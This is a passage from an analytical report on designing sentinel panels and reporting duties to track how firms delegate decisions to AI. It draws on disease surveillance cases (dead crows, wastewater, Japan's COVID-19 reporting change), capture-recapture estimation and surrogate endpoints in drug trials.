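With a panel of the three sensitive sectors, auditors would need to sample only about 60 decisions a year for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. But the panel would give a reading of 30%, more than four times the national share. A panel of three of the other sectors would give a reading of 3%, less than half the national share, and auditors would need to sample about 3,800 decisions a year to detect the increase. Sectors that hand over decisions early may also be unusual in ways that make them a poor guide to what the others will do later.

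A panel meant to serve both purposes therefore needs both kinds of sector. Designers could choose the sensitive sectors where they have a known reason to expect early change, and draw the rest at random from each type of sector. Analysts should publish the two results separately, because a simple average of the six sectors above would be 16.5%, which describes neither group and is more than twice the national share.

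Once the panel is running, its members should change as little as possible. Lee, Arab and colleagues (2018), in *Deploying digital health data to optimize influenza surveillance*, found that sentinel systems with the same reporting locations from season to season supported robust inference and prediction. When Scarpino and colleagues included Google Flu Trends, an estimate of influenza based on internet searches, as a candidate alongside the simulated clinics in Texas, the algorithm chose it first, but Google later took it offline. A panel that depended on one firm's records could lose its data in the same way, so its designers could recruit a second firm in each sector and compare the two while both were still reporting.

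## Lead time: how much warning a sentinel gives

Sensitive sectors give useful early warning only if the rest of the economy follows late enough for someone to act in between. The lead time is the interval between a change in the sentinel and the same change in the target population. Part of it goes on collecting the data, publishing them and checking that the change is real. What remains is the usable warning:

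usable warning = lead time − time to collect, publish and confirm

Suppose delegation in a panel rises nine months before it rises elsewhere. If analysts need three months to collect and publish the figures, and wait three more for the next quarter's figures to confirm the rise, three months remain to act. With a lead of five months, the confirmed warning would come a month too late. How long confirmation takes depends partly on how many false alarms people will accept.

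### Dead crows before human cases

West Nile virus kills many of the crows it infects, but its 1999 outbreak in and around New York didn't show whether dead birds give early warning. *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus* explains that laboratories confirmed the virus in birds and people at the same time, in late September. Sightings of dead crows had increased in June, but later tests found no virus in birds collected before the first human illness.

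New York State was better prepared in 2000. Eidson, Kramer and colleagues (2001), in *Dead bird surveillance as an early warning system for West Nile virus*, describe a system that took in reports of 71,332 sick or dead birds. Laboratories tested 3,976 dead birds and found the virus in 1,263. The first person to fall ill that year did so on 20 July, which gives these leads:

| Birds | Found | Result known | Days from finding to first human illness | Days from result to first human illness |
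|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crow, Long Island | 1 April | August or later | 110 | None |
| Two crows, Rockland County | 22 May | 9 June | 59 | 41 |

The paper's main claim of more than three months' warning seems to rest on the Long Island crow, which lay in a freezer until August. The Rockland County crows gave usable warning of closer to six weeks. Eidson and colleagues acknowledge that many positive results came too late to guide prevention before the first human case.

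Counting dead crows without testing them is less specific than testing, but it avoids the laboratory delay, which was 18 days for the Rockland County birds. Sightings rose steeply in early July, before the first human illness. In *Dead crow densities and human cases of West Nile virus* (2001), Eidson, Miller and colleagues found high densities of dead crows on Staten Island, which had ten human cases, and low densities in upstate counties with none.

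Testing only the best sentinel species, crows and their relatives such as jays, would also have delayed confirmation of the virus. In some counties the first infected bird belonged to another species, and the median delay there would have been 11 days. Eidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing all species until the virus is found, then narrowing the search. A panel limited to the sectors that its designers expected to change first could likewise detect change late.

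Finding an infected bird early in the season made a human case more likely but didn't guarantee one. *Early-Season Avian Deaths from West Nile Virus as Warnings of Human Infection* (Guptill, Julian and colleagues, 2003) compared US counties that found an infected bird before early August with counties that found one only later. In 2001, 30% of the early counties went on to report a human case, against 4.7% of the others, a ratio of 6.4. In 2002 the figures were 45% and 19%, and the ratio fell to 2.4. Human cases had increased about fifty-fold by then, so a county without an early infected bird was no longer especially safe.

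### Friends of randomly chosen students

People with many contacts tend to catch an infection early, but mapping a whole social network to find them is usually impractical. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, instead picked people at random, asked them to name friends, and monitored those friends. Someone with more friends has more people who could name them, so they are named more often. If people have μ friends on average, with variance σ², a named friend has μ + σ²/μ friends on average. For example, if half the students at a college have two friends and half have ten, the average is 6 and the variance is 16, so a named friend has about 8.7 friends on average.

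Christakis and Fowler followed 319 randomly chosen Harvard undergraduates, and 425 friends whom those students named, through the influenza outbreak of late 2009. The outbreak came earlier among the friends, but how much earlier depended on the case definition. The lead was 13.9 days (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6) based on diagnoses by medical staff, and only 3.2 days based on symptoms that students reported themselves. Medical staff diagnosed influenza in 8% of the students, while 32% reported having it.

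The estimate of 13.9 days used four months of data, which nobody has at the start of an outbreak. Christakis and Fowler therefore refitted their model for each day, using only the data up to that day. The friends' lead first became statistically significant on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak in diagnoses. Testing every day makes a false positive more likely, so the lead may not have been reliably detectable as early as day 16.

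Designers of a panel could ask randomly chosen firms to name a supplier or customer and then recruit the firms named. The named firms would be unusually well connected, and would probably delegate to AI early if delegation spread from firm to firm, as it might from retailers to their suppliers. If firms delegate because AI models have become cheaper for everyone, the named firms may not delegate any earlier than the rest. Christakis and Fowler suggest following both groups for this reason. The random group shows the general trend, and if the named group delegates earlier, that is evidence of spread through contacts.

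The lead is expected to vary with the setting. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compared ways of choosing whom to watch in three networks and found that the best choice depends on the goal, the network and how contagious the disease is. Watching the most connected people gave the earliest and most accurate signal for diseases that spread slowly, but could mislead when a disease spread fast.

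### Sewage before reported COVID-19 cases

Many people infected with the coronavirus shed it in their stool before they have symptoms, so its concentration in sewage can rise before case counts do. *Making Waves* (Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet, 2021) lists eight studies whose estimates of this lead time range from 0 to 14 days. The longest estimate, from Gandhinagar in India, came from inspecting the curves by eye. The three researchers all work for a company that tests wastewater, but they argue that no single lead time exists.

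Part of wastewater's lead over testing came from delays in reporting test results. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Tracks Community Infection Dynamics* reviews a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in the spring of 2020. The virus in sewage led positive tests by six to eight days when researchers used the date each result was reported, but by zero to two days when they used the date the specimen was collected.

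The lead also changed as testing expanded. In *Metrics to relate COVID-19 wastewater data to clinical testing dynamics*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2022) dated Boston's cases by when specimens were collected, which removes the reporting delay. Before mid-August 2020, many people had trouble getting a test, and sewage still led cases by 6.2 days. After that, when walk-up testing was available, they found no significant lead. The change came from infected people getting tested sooner, not from the virus appearing later in sewage.

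The lead also shrank in Detroit, which *Community case study* attributes to new variants with shorter incubation times. *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* found that sewage gave one to two weeks' warning when infections were rising but no early sign of a decline. A likely reason is that people keep shedding the virus after the peak. Similarly, a lead measured while firms are handing decisions over to AI might not hold if they began to take decisions back.

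Laboratory delays then reduce any lead. At care homes studied in *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities*, results took a median of 26 hours for Tuesday samples but 74 hours for Friday samples, because laboratory staff didn't work at weekends. If sewage gave a two-day lead, the result from a typical Friday sample would arrive too late to be a usable warning.

A panel could easily produce an artificial lead of the New Haven kind. If analysts compared quick software logs from the panel with slow official statistics for everyone else, the panel would seem to lead by months even if all sectors had changed on the same day. Learning of the change sooner would still be useful, but it wouldn't give anyone time to act before the other sectors changed. To measure a true lead, analysts would have to date decisions inside and outside the panel by when they took effect.

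Sewage data can be useful without any lead. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* (Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent lead in five years of weekly data from Munich. But the amount of virus per reported case rose markedly after mandatory testing ended in March 2023, which showed how many infections the official count was missing. Olesen and colleagues think such independent confirmation matters more than a few days' notice.

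### Estimating a lead from two series

Analysts usually estimate a lead by sliding one series along the other. They correlate each week's sentinel figure with the target population's figure for the same week, then with the next week's, and so on, and choose the offset with the highest correlation. *Identification of Statewide Hotspots for Respiratory Disease Targets Using Wastewater Monitoring Data* gives these correlations for coronavirus in Ohio's sewage:

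| Offset | With reported cases | With positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| One week | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Two weeks | 0.96 | 0.86 |

By this method, sewage led reported cases by at least two weeks (the correlation was still rising at that lag) but didn't lead positive tests. The two clinical series covered different areas, and the case count included suspected as well as confirmed infections.

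The best offset often beats its neighbours only narrowly, as 0.96 beats 0.93 here. Olesen and colleagues point out that a health official might sensibly prefer an earlier but slightly worse prediction. Smoothing can also lengthen the apparent lead. A seven-day average of today and the previous six days is centred on three days ago, so comparing sewage with that average adds about three days.

A single epidemic is a poor basis for estimating lead time, even with hundreds of daily readings. Each reading is close to the one before, so together they describe little more than one rise and one fall. Any two curves that each rise and fall once will match well at some offset, whether or not they are related. A single epidemic also can't show how much the lead time varies between epidemics.

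In *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) compared several waves over five and a half years of sampling in Montpellier. They shifted the sewage series one day at a time against 15 health indicators to find the best offsets. The sewage signal led most test-based indicators by an average of 10 days, give or take 7, but the best offset varied greatly between waves. In the first Omicron wave, symptom-based indicators rose before the sewage signal. About 27% of the best offsets were not statistically significant. They also caution that they found these leads in hindsight, which is not the same as forecasting.

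Suppose a panel has led the rest of the economy in five episodes, by 2, 5, 6, 9 and 13 months. The average lead is 7 months, but if leads are normally distributed, the 95% range for the sixth lead runs from about 6 months behind to 20 months ahead. After only one episode, analysts couldn't calculate a range.

A general handover of decisions to AI would give analysts only one episode from which to measure lead time. They could get more by treating each type of decision separately, so that refunds, staff scheduling and the choice of suppliers each had its own rise in delegation and its own lead time. These episodes wouldn't be fully independent, because a better AI model could set off several at once, but they would give some idea of how much lead times vary.

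### How a past lead can shrink

Leads can also change because the underlying process speeds up. In a simple threshold model, a sector starts to delegate when AI's advantage over human decision-makers exceeds the sector's barrier, which stands for everything that holds delegation back, such as liability, regulation and poor records. Suppose three hypothetical sectors have barriers of 2, 3 and 6, and AI's advantage starts at zero. It either grows by 1 a year throughout, or speeds up to 4 a year once the first sector has switched:

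| Sector | Barrier | Switches with steady growth | Switches with faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | After 2 years | After 2 years |
| Second | 3 | After 3 years | After 2 years 3 months |
| Third | 6 | After 6 years | After 3 years |

The first sector's lead over another is the gap between their barriers divided by the rate of growth. With steady growth, the first sector leads the second by one year and the third by four years. With faster growth, those leads shrink to three months and one year, even though the barriers haven't changed.

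The effect on usable warning is even larger because the delays stay the same. Suppose publication and confirmation take six months. With steady growth, the second sector gets six months' warning and the third gets three and a half years. With faster growth, the third sector gets six months' warning, and the warning for the second comes three months late.

Growth might speed up because AI suppliers spend their revenue from the first sector on better products. Barriers could also fall once insurers and regulators had seen the first sector delegate safely. If growth stayed steady, a fall in the third sector's barrier from 6 to 4 would cut its delay from four years to two. A new law could instead raise the barrier and lengthen the lead. Data from before the first switch would show none of these changes, so analysts would do better to keep estimating the barriers and the growth rate than to rely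 on a lead in years measured once.

### What is known about leads in AI use

The published data on AI use mostly show how far apart sectors are, not how long one takes to follow another. In a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, compared with 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

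Turning that gap into a lead time requires strong assumptions. Suppose all firms follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, and overall use rises from 18% to 22% in six months, as firms expect. Overall use would then take about 3.4 years to reach 55%, roughly where the very large firms already are. A rise to only 21% would give 4.5 years, and a rise to 23% would give 2.8 years. An error of one percentage point in the forecast changes the estimated lead time by more than six months.

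An earlier study, *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025), put use at around 7% of firms and also found higher use in information technology and professional services than in construction, which suggests that the ranking of sectors is fairly stable. But the Census Bureau reworded its question between the two studies, so the difference between 7% and 18% can't be treated as a growth rate.

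Some gaps may never close, in which case they aren't leads. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. The mix of workers and firms in each country explains an important share of these differences. A country with few large software companies won't reach the American level of use just by waiting, and the same may be true of a sector made up of small builders.

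Formal adoption of AI by a firm and use by its workers also don't happen in a fixed order. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI at firms that hadn't formally adopted it, and firms that had adopted it but whose workers didn't use it for their tasks. Two-thirds of the firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks, so a sector could lead in AI use and still be late to delegate decisions.

The survey gives a realistic idea of publication delay. Its reference period ended in January 2026, and the Census Bureau's page for the paper is dated 7 May, more than three months later. With faster growth in the threshold model, the second sector would have switched before figures with that delay came out, even if nobody waited to confirm them.

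## Sentinel sites or a duty on everyone to report

The Census Bureau learns about AI use by surveying a sample of firms. A government could instead require every firm to report when it hands a decision to AI, much as doctors must report certain diseases. A legal duty on everyone who encounters a case to report it is called notifiable reporting. Many cases go unreported despite such a duty, although it seems safer than relying on a few sites because nobody has to ask whether those sites are representative.

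### Acting on each case or following a trend

When a doctor diagnoses Legionnaires' disease, health officials want to find the contaminated water before anyone else gets sick, so every missed case matters. For influenza, a steady sample of cases is enough to show when the season starts and peaks, and nobody tries to trace every case.

Testing a sample is also much cheaper. WHO's *Taking stock of influenza surveillance in the newly independent states* (2012) compares two sets of influenza tests from Russia's 2010–11 season. Sentinel sites tested 1,523 specimens, while the universal system tested 56,322. Both sets showed similar timing and intensity of influenza spread.

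Which system gives faster or more detailed data depends on how a country runs it. WHO says sentinel sites provide more timely reports and more standardised information on each patient. But in Japan, the universal system for COVID-19 produced daily figures, while the sentinel system produces weekly ones.

### How many cases a legal duty brings in

In 2002, Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose reviewed 33 American studies of notifiable disease reporting. The share of cases that reached the health authorities ranged from 9% to 99%, and depended mainly on the disease. It averaged 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis, and 49% for all other diseases. Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues (2011), in *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006*, found that fewer than half of cases were reported for 49 of 53 diseases.

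Compulsory reporting misses cases at several stages. *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases* gives the example of dengue, which causes symptoms in only about one in five people infected. Some of those people don't see a doctor, some doctors misdiagnose them, and some reports get lost. Suppose half of the people with symptoms see a doctor, who recognises dengue 80% of the time and reports 80% of the cases recognised. The authorities would learn of only about 6% of infections, even though most doctors were obeying the law.

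Universal reporting, even when incomplete, is much better than a sparse sentinel network at catching rare events. In the earlier example of 20 people in France with a new strain of influenza, the chance that at least one of them saw a sentinel doctor was about 15%. If every doctor had a duty to report but only 9% of cases were reported, the lowest figure in the 2002 review, the chance of at least one report would be about 85%. This assumes that doctors recognise the case and that each report is independent of the others.

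### Estimating the missed cases from two lists

Nobody can count unreported cases directly, but two incomplete lists of the same cases can give an estimate. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose that a regulator has 60 reports of AI systems making payments outside their authority, and that insurers have 50 claims for the same kind of event. Twenty events are on both lists. The regulator therefore knows of 20 of the insurers' 50 events, or 40%. If it knows of 40% of all events too, the total is 60 ÷ 0.4, or 150. In general:

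estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

The two lists contain 90 different events between them, so the estimate implies that another 60 are on neither.

*Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010* (Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss, 2016) applied the method to a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis. The city's health department had reports of 1,300 patients, hospital discharge records showed 1,525, and 631 were on both lists. The formula gives about 3,140 patients in all, so only 41% had been reported to the department.

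This works only if the lists are accurate. When Arakaki and colleagues checked medical charts from 2008 to 2010, 33% of the hospital records lacked supporting documentation. Patients who never had the disease inflate the hospital list without adding to the overlap, which makes reporting look less complete than it was. If a third of the patients on the whole hospital list never had the disease, and none of them were among the 631, completeness would be about 62% instead of 41%.

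The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make an event more or less likely to be on the other. Severe events often break this assumption because they attract attention from everyone. Suppose there are 100 severe and 100 minor events, and that each list independently catches 80% of the severe ones and 20% of the minor ones. Each list then has 100 events, and 68 are on both. The formula gives a total of 147, short of the true 200. Analysts can avoid this error by applying the formula separately to severe and minor events, which gives 100 for each, but they can only do this for differences they know about.

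Neither list can include an event that nobody noticed. If an AI system made a payment outside its authority and the firm never found out, there would be no report and no insurance claim, and the estimate would leave it out too.

### Japan's change of system in May 2023

From early 2020, Japanese doctors had to report every COVID-19 case as soon as they diagnosed it. Sato, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 in Japan*, say this was effective for tracing infections and containing clusters early on but became an excessive burden as the epidemic grew. In the summer 2022 wave, doctors reported nearly 11 million cases in 16 weeks, or almost 700,000 a week.

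The government dropped the duty in two steps. From 26 September 2022, doctors filed individual reports only for older, pregnant and high-risk patients and those who needed hospital care, though officials still counted the total. On 8 May 2023, the government moved COVID-19 into the same legal category as seasonal influenza. From then on, about 5,000 clinics and hospitals, most of them already influenza sentinel sites, reported weekly counts instead.

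Murakami, Hashimoto and colleagues had already tested the idea on the all-case data. In a municipal trial of COVID-19 outpatient sentinel surveillance, they picked "virtual" sentinel sites from the national database and compared the sites' counts with the full record. Cases per site followed the weekly trend, but estimates of the total number of patients were too high, with a standard error of 10–20%. Adding sites reduced both the error and the overestimate. Japan's health ministry put the error for the existing influenza network at 10% or less.

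Arima, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel Surveillance of COVID-19*, argue for the change. They worked at the national institute that published the new figures, so they aren't neutral, but their main argument is sound. All-case counts depended on how motivated doctors were to report and on who got tested, both of which changed during the pandemic. A fixed set of sites with one procedure is less affected by these changes. The same sites also report influenza on the same form, so people can compare the two diseases directly.

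Even when the set of sentinel sites is fixed, the work they do can change. Tanabe, Ito and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison of COVID-19 Sentinel Surveillance and COVID-19 School Absentee Surveillance in Japan* that sentinel counts vary with how much COVID-19 care the sites provide. If a clinic stops seeing COVID-19 patients, its count falls even if just as many people are ill.

The main loss was prompt information on deaths. Before the change, officials published daily counts of deaths reported by the prefectures. Afterwards, according to the ministry's 2023 overview of COVID-19 monitoring, the regular source was monthly population statistics, which give total deaths after two months and causes of death after five. The ministry also planned a quicker estimate of excess deaths, based on figures from municipalities that could supply them. Wakabayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in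 *Longitudinal characterization of COVID-19 across a surveillance transition in Japan*, had weekly death counts only up to the week before the switch, so they couldn't calculate the share of reported cases that ended in death for any later wave.

The change also broke the series of case counts. The two systems' published figures overlap for only four weeks, in spring 2023. Wakabayashi and colleagues used those weeks to calculate a conversion factor of 55 between cases per sentinel site and national figures, then applied it to the following two and a half years. They present the result as a way to continue the description, not as a precise count of infections. If people with mild symptoms became half as likely to see a doctor after 2023, the converted figures would halve even if the number of infections stayed the same. Sato and colleagues chose not to compare the two periods quantitatively.

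### Where sentinel and universal counts disagreed

A longer overlap in Latin America gives a better test. Redondo-Bravo, Zureick and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Universal and Sentinel Surveillance Data*, compared the two kinds of COVID-19 data in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, over periods of about seven months to two and a half years. For 17 of 21 measures, such as hospital admissions and deaths, the correlation between the two systems was at least 0.66.

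The exceptions were in places with few sentinel sites. Chile had 41 outpatient sites among more than 4,000 clinics, and the correlation for outpatient cases was only 0.09. In Argentina, three sentinel hospitals represented 410 hospitals. Their counts of COVID-19 admissions had a correlation of 0.85 with the national figures, but the correlation for deaths was only 0.41, probably because three hospitals see plenty of patients but too few deaths in a week to show a trend. In Mexico, which had 362 sentinel hospitals, the correlation for deaths was 0.96.

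Sentinel data also gave no earlier warning. In most cases the two series moved together or the sentinel series was a week behind. It was four weeks behind for outpatient cases in Chile and five for deaths in Argentina, but those two delays are uncertain because the correlations were so weak.

### Japan's wider definition and smaller network

Japan changed its network again on 7 April 2025, and sentinel sites now also count acute respiratory infections of any kind. The patient must have a cough, sore throat, breathlessness, or a runny or blocked nose that began within the past ten days, and a doctor must suspect an infection. The definition doesn't require fever because, as the ministry explains in its September 2025 report, patients in a future epidemic might often not have one.

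At the same time, the number of sites fell from about 5,000 to about 3,000. Shizuoka Prefecture attributes the drop to uneven coverage after public health centres merged, clinics that were struggling to continue, and the extra work of the new counts. Kunihiko Takahashi (2024) had used past reports to simulate a network of 2,976 sites, with one children's clinic per 75,000 people and one general clinic per 100,000. The ministry checked the smaller network for the country and for each prefecture, but said in February 2025 that it had no plans to check individual health-centre areas. In Kanagawa, the number of children's clinics in the network fell from 236 to 144 (Kanagawa Prefecture, 2026).

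The cut also led Iwate Prefecture, which went from 62 sites to 44, to suspend its public influenza alerts while national officials checked whether the old thresholds still worked. A panel that replaced some of its firms would also need to check its old thresholds.

The Japan Times (2025) reported that the ministry wanted the new counts to help it spot unknown illnesses quickly. Some sites send swabs to public laboratories, which test them for a fixed list of viruses. In a question to the ministry, someone objected that such tests can't find a new disease. The national guideline relies instead on counting patients whose illness the standard tests can't identify, since a rise could be an early sign of something new. That might work once an unknown disease is fairly common, but 3,000 sites could miss the first cases.

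### Why twelve countries kept universal reporting

Health officials from 12 former Soviet countries had considered a similar change at a WHO meeting in Istanbul in November 2011. Health services in these countries had reported all acute respiratory infections for decades. Nine of the 12 had recently added sentinel sites for influenza-like illness, and the participants agreed that these filled an important gap. But they thought it was too early to decide whether sentinel sites could replace universal reporting.

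The main reason was that some of the countries had no separate system for detecting unusual outbreaks. They relied on a clumsy universal count, which sentinel sites couldn't replace for that purpose. Universal reports also covered infections other than influenza, and these remained a major cause of illness and death among children in some of the countries.

With both systems in place, doctors at sentinel sites recorded many patients twice, because health insurers often didn't recognise "influenza-like illness" as a diagnosis. Some staff didn't understand how the two case definitions differed. A firm on a sector panel could have similar problems if the panel and the firm's regulator defined a delegated decision differently.

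### What existing duties to report on AI record

Governments have begun to require reports about AI, but mostly about its consequences. In March 2025, New York State added a question to the notice that larger employers must file before mass layoffs, asking whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for them. News reports in the following months found no company that had ticked the box. Automation may have caused none of those layoffs, or employers may not have regarded it as the reason or may not have wanted to say so.

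The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require more. Large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled. Even a complete set of these reports wouldn't measure delegation, because a firm that handed decisions to AI without changing its staff would have nothing to report.

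The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply certain high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to register them in an EU database. Public authorities must register their use of these systems. Suppliers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, usually within 15 days of learning of the incident, or ten if someone has died. The registration and reporting duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

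Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms to report delegation, but only for one kind of decision. When a platform removes or restricts a user's content, it must issue a statement that gives its reasons and discloses whether it used automated means to decide. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to a public database.

| Duty | What it records | Does it record delegation? |
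|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Whether automation was a reason for job losses | No, only a possible consequence |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (bill) | Jobs lost, gained, changed or left unfilled because of AI | No, only possible consequences |
| AI Act registration | Which high-risk systems are available, and which ones public bodies use | No, only where it could happen |
| AI Act incident reports | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | No, only some cases that end badly |
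| Digital Services Act statements | Whether a platform used automation to restrict content | Yes, for that type of decision |

The last row shows that a government can require reports on who decided, at least when software already logs every decision. Such a requirement would be much harder to apply to a small builder choosing a supplier. A moderator who approved AI recommendations without reading them would also be as hard to classify as the clerk.

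### Using both systems for delegation

Public health agencies usually use both sentinel sites and a universal duty to report. In Japan, every doctor must report 91 diseases, including Legionnaires' disease, while sentinel sites report 25, including influenza (Ehime Prefecture, 2025). In *WHO Regional Office for Europe guidance for sentinel influenza surveillance in humans*, Brown, Jorgensen and colleagues (2011) warn against expanding a sentinel network into a universal one to detect the start of a pandemic, because they expect this to produce more data of lower quality.

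The same division would suit some kinds of delegation. Refunds, invoices and staff schedules are like influenza, because there are far too many for firms to report each one and the trend is what matters, so a sentinel panel could follow them. Universal reporting would be better for rare decisions with serious effects. For example, a rule might require a report whenever an AI system commits a firm to more than €10 million without anyone opening the record, or makes a decision the firm had reserved for people. Even if most firms ignored the rule, a few reports would show that such things were happening.

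A type of decision could also move from one list to the other, as COVID-19 did. While AI systems rarely dismissed employees, each case would deserve a report and perhaps an investigation. Once they did so thousands of times a week, most reports would go unused, and a panel would track the trend better. Officials would need to run both systems during the change, preferably for much longer than Japan's four weeks.

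The comparison with disease is weaker when it comes to reporting. A patient feels ill and goes to a doctor, who has little reason to hide the diagnosis. Delegation may cause no symptoms, and the firm that chose it would also have to report it. The firm's staff may not know it has happened, since a clerk who approves 600 payments a day might sincerely believe she is making the decisions. A duty to report would probably reveal firms that had delegated openly, with written permissions, but miss many that had drifted into it.

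Serious incidents are also a poor guide to how much delegation there is. If AI systems became more reliable, incident reports could fall while firms handed over more decisions. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could advance far without any single event meeting a legal definition of harm. So sentinel sites would have to do most of the monitoring for the part of the problem that most needs early warning.

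A panel could at least show how well the duty to report was working. Suppose auditors find 40 reportable events at panel firms, of which the firms had reported ten. Reporting would be about 25% complete. If the regulator had received 300 reports from the whole economy, the estimated total would be 1,200 events. Because the completeness rate is based on only 40 events, the 95% range would be roughly 750 to 2,100. The true total could well be higher, because firms that expect auditors are likely to report more conscientiously than others.

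Auditors will sometimes be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system made a decision. Japan's unidentified infections suggest that auditors could count those cases separately instead of forcing them into one category. If their share rose from 5% to 15% of the decisions sampled, firms might be delegating in ways that the case definition did not cover.

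## Validating a leading indicator: lessons from surrogate endpoints in medicine

A panel could count delegated decisions accurately and still mislead people if the count and the outcome that matters moved in different directions. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because drug trials often rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early or easy measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. A trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but may need years to show that it prevents strokes.

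### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether this saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) accepted patients between six days and two years after a heart attack if they had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026). Doctors first gave the drugs openly, and only patients who responded entered the main double-blind comparison with placebo, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registry record. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or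 flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The organisers stopped both drugs in April 1989. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, the drugs would have looked successful, because everyone in the comparison had extra beats that the drugs could suppress. Arrhythmia accounts for most of the difference in deaths, so the drugs may have triggered fatal rhythms, but the trial did not establish the mechanism.

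*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, extending it without direct evidence to conditions such as cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Evidence against a surrogate, like evidence for one, comes from particular drugs and patients.

### Testing a surrogate within one trial

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out its main requirement in terms of the rate at which patients reach the outcome. In simpler notation, with *T* for the outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment, it is:

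P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of the patient's outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and an effect on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome.

Suppose 10% of patients with suppressed beats die and 20% of the others do, whichever treatment they take. A drug that raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 30% to 80% then lowers mortality from 17% to 12%, and the surrogate accounts for the whole difference. If patients with suppressed beats died more often on the drug than on placebo, the surrogate would fail.

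The test is hard to pass convincingly because it requires showing that no effect remains, and a small trial may find none simply because it is imprecise. It can also give the wrong answer when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. Patients who have few extra beats without a drug may have healthier hearts than those who need a drug to have so few. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same number of extra beats is then unfair, even though the trial assigned treatments at random.

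In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced the yes-or-no test with the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ total effect)

If a drug cuts the death rate by 10 percentage points, and by 4 points after adjustment for the surrogate, the proportion explained by the surrogate is 60%. But the measure isn't a true proportion, because it can exceed 100%. If a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients through the surrogate and causes 8 through a side effect, the total effect is 2 deaths prevented, the adjusted effect is 8 deaths caused, and the formula gives 1 − (−8 ÷ 2), or 500%. The estimate is also very unstable when the total effect is close to zero, because the formula divides by it.

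A simpler calculation is to divide a drug's effect on the outcome by its effect on the surrogate. If a drug suppresses extra beats in 50 more patients out of every 100 and prevents 5 deaths per 100, the ratio is 0.1. Using that ratio to predict the next drug's effect on deaths assumes that the ratio is the same from drug to drug, which a single trial can't test.

### Comparing effects across trials

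In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed checking it with data from many trials. For patient *i* in trial *j*, a basic version of their model is:

*S*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + αⱼ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*T*ᵢⱼ = *b*ⱼ + βⱼ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ

Here αⱼ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial *j*, βⱼ is its effect on the outcome, and *e* and *u* are the differences between patients, on the surrogate and the outcome respectively, that treatment doesn't explain. The individual-level R², which is the squared correlation between *e* and *u*, is high if patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the outcome. The trial-level R², which is the share of the variation in βⱼ that αⱼ explains, is high if treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

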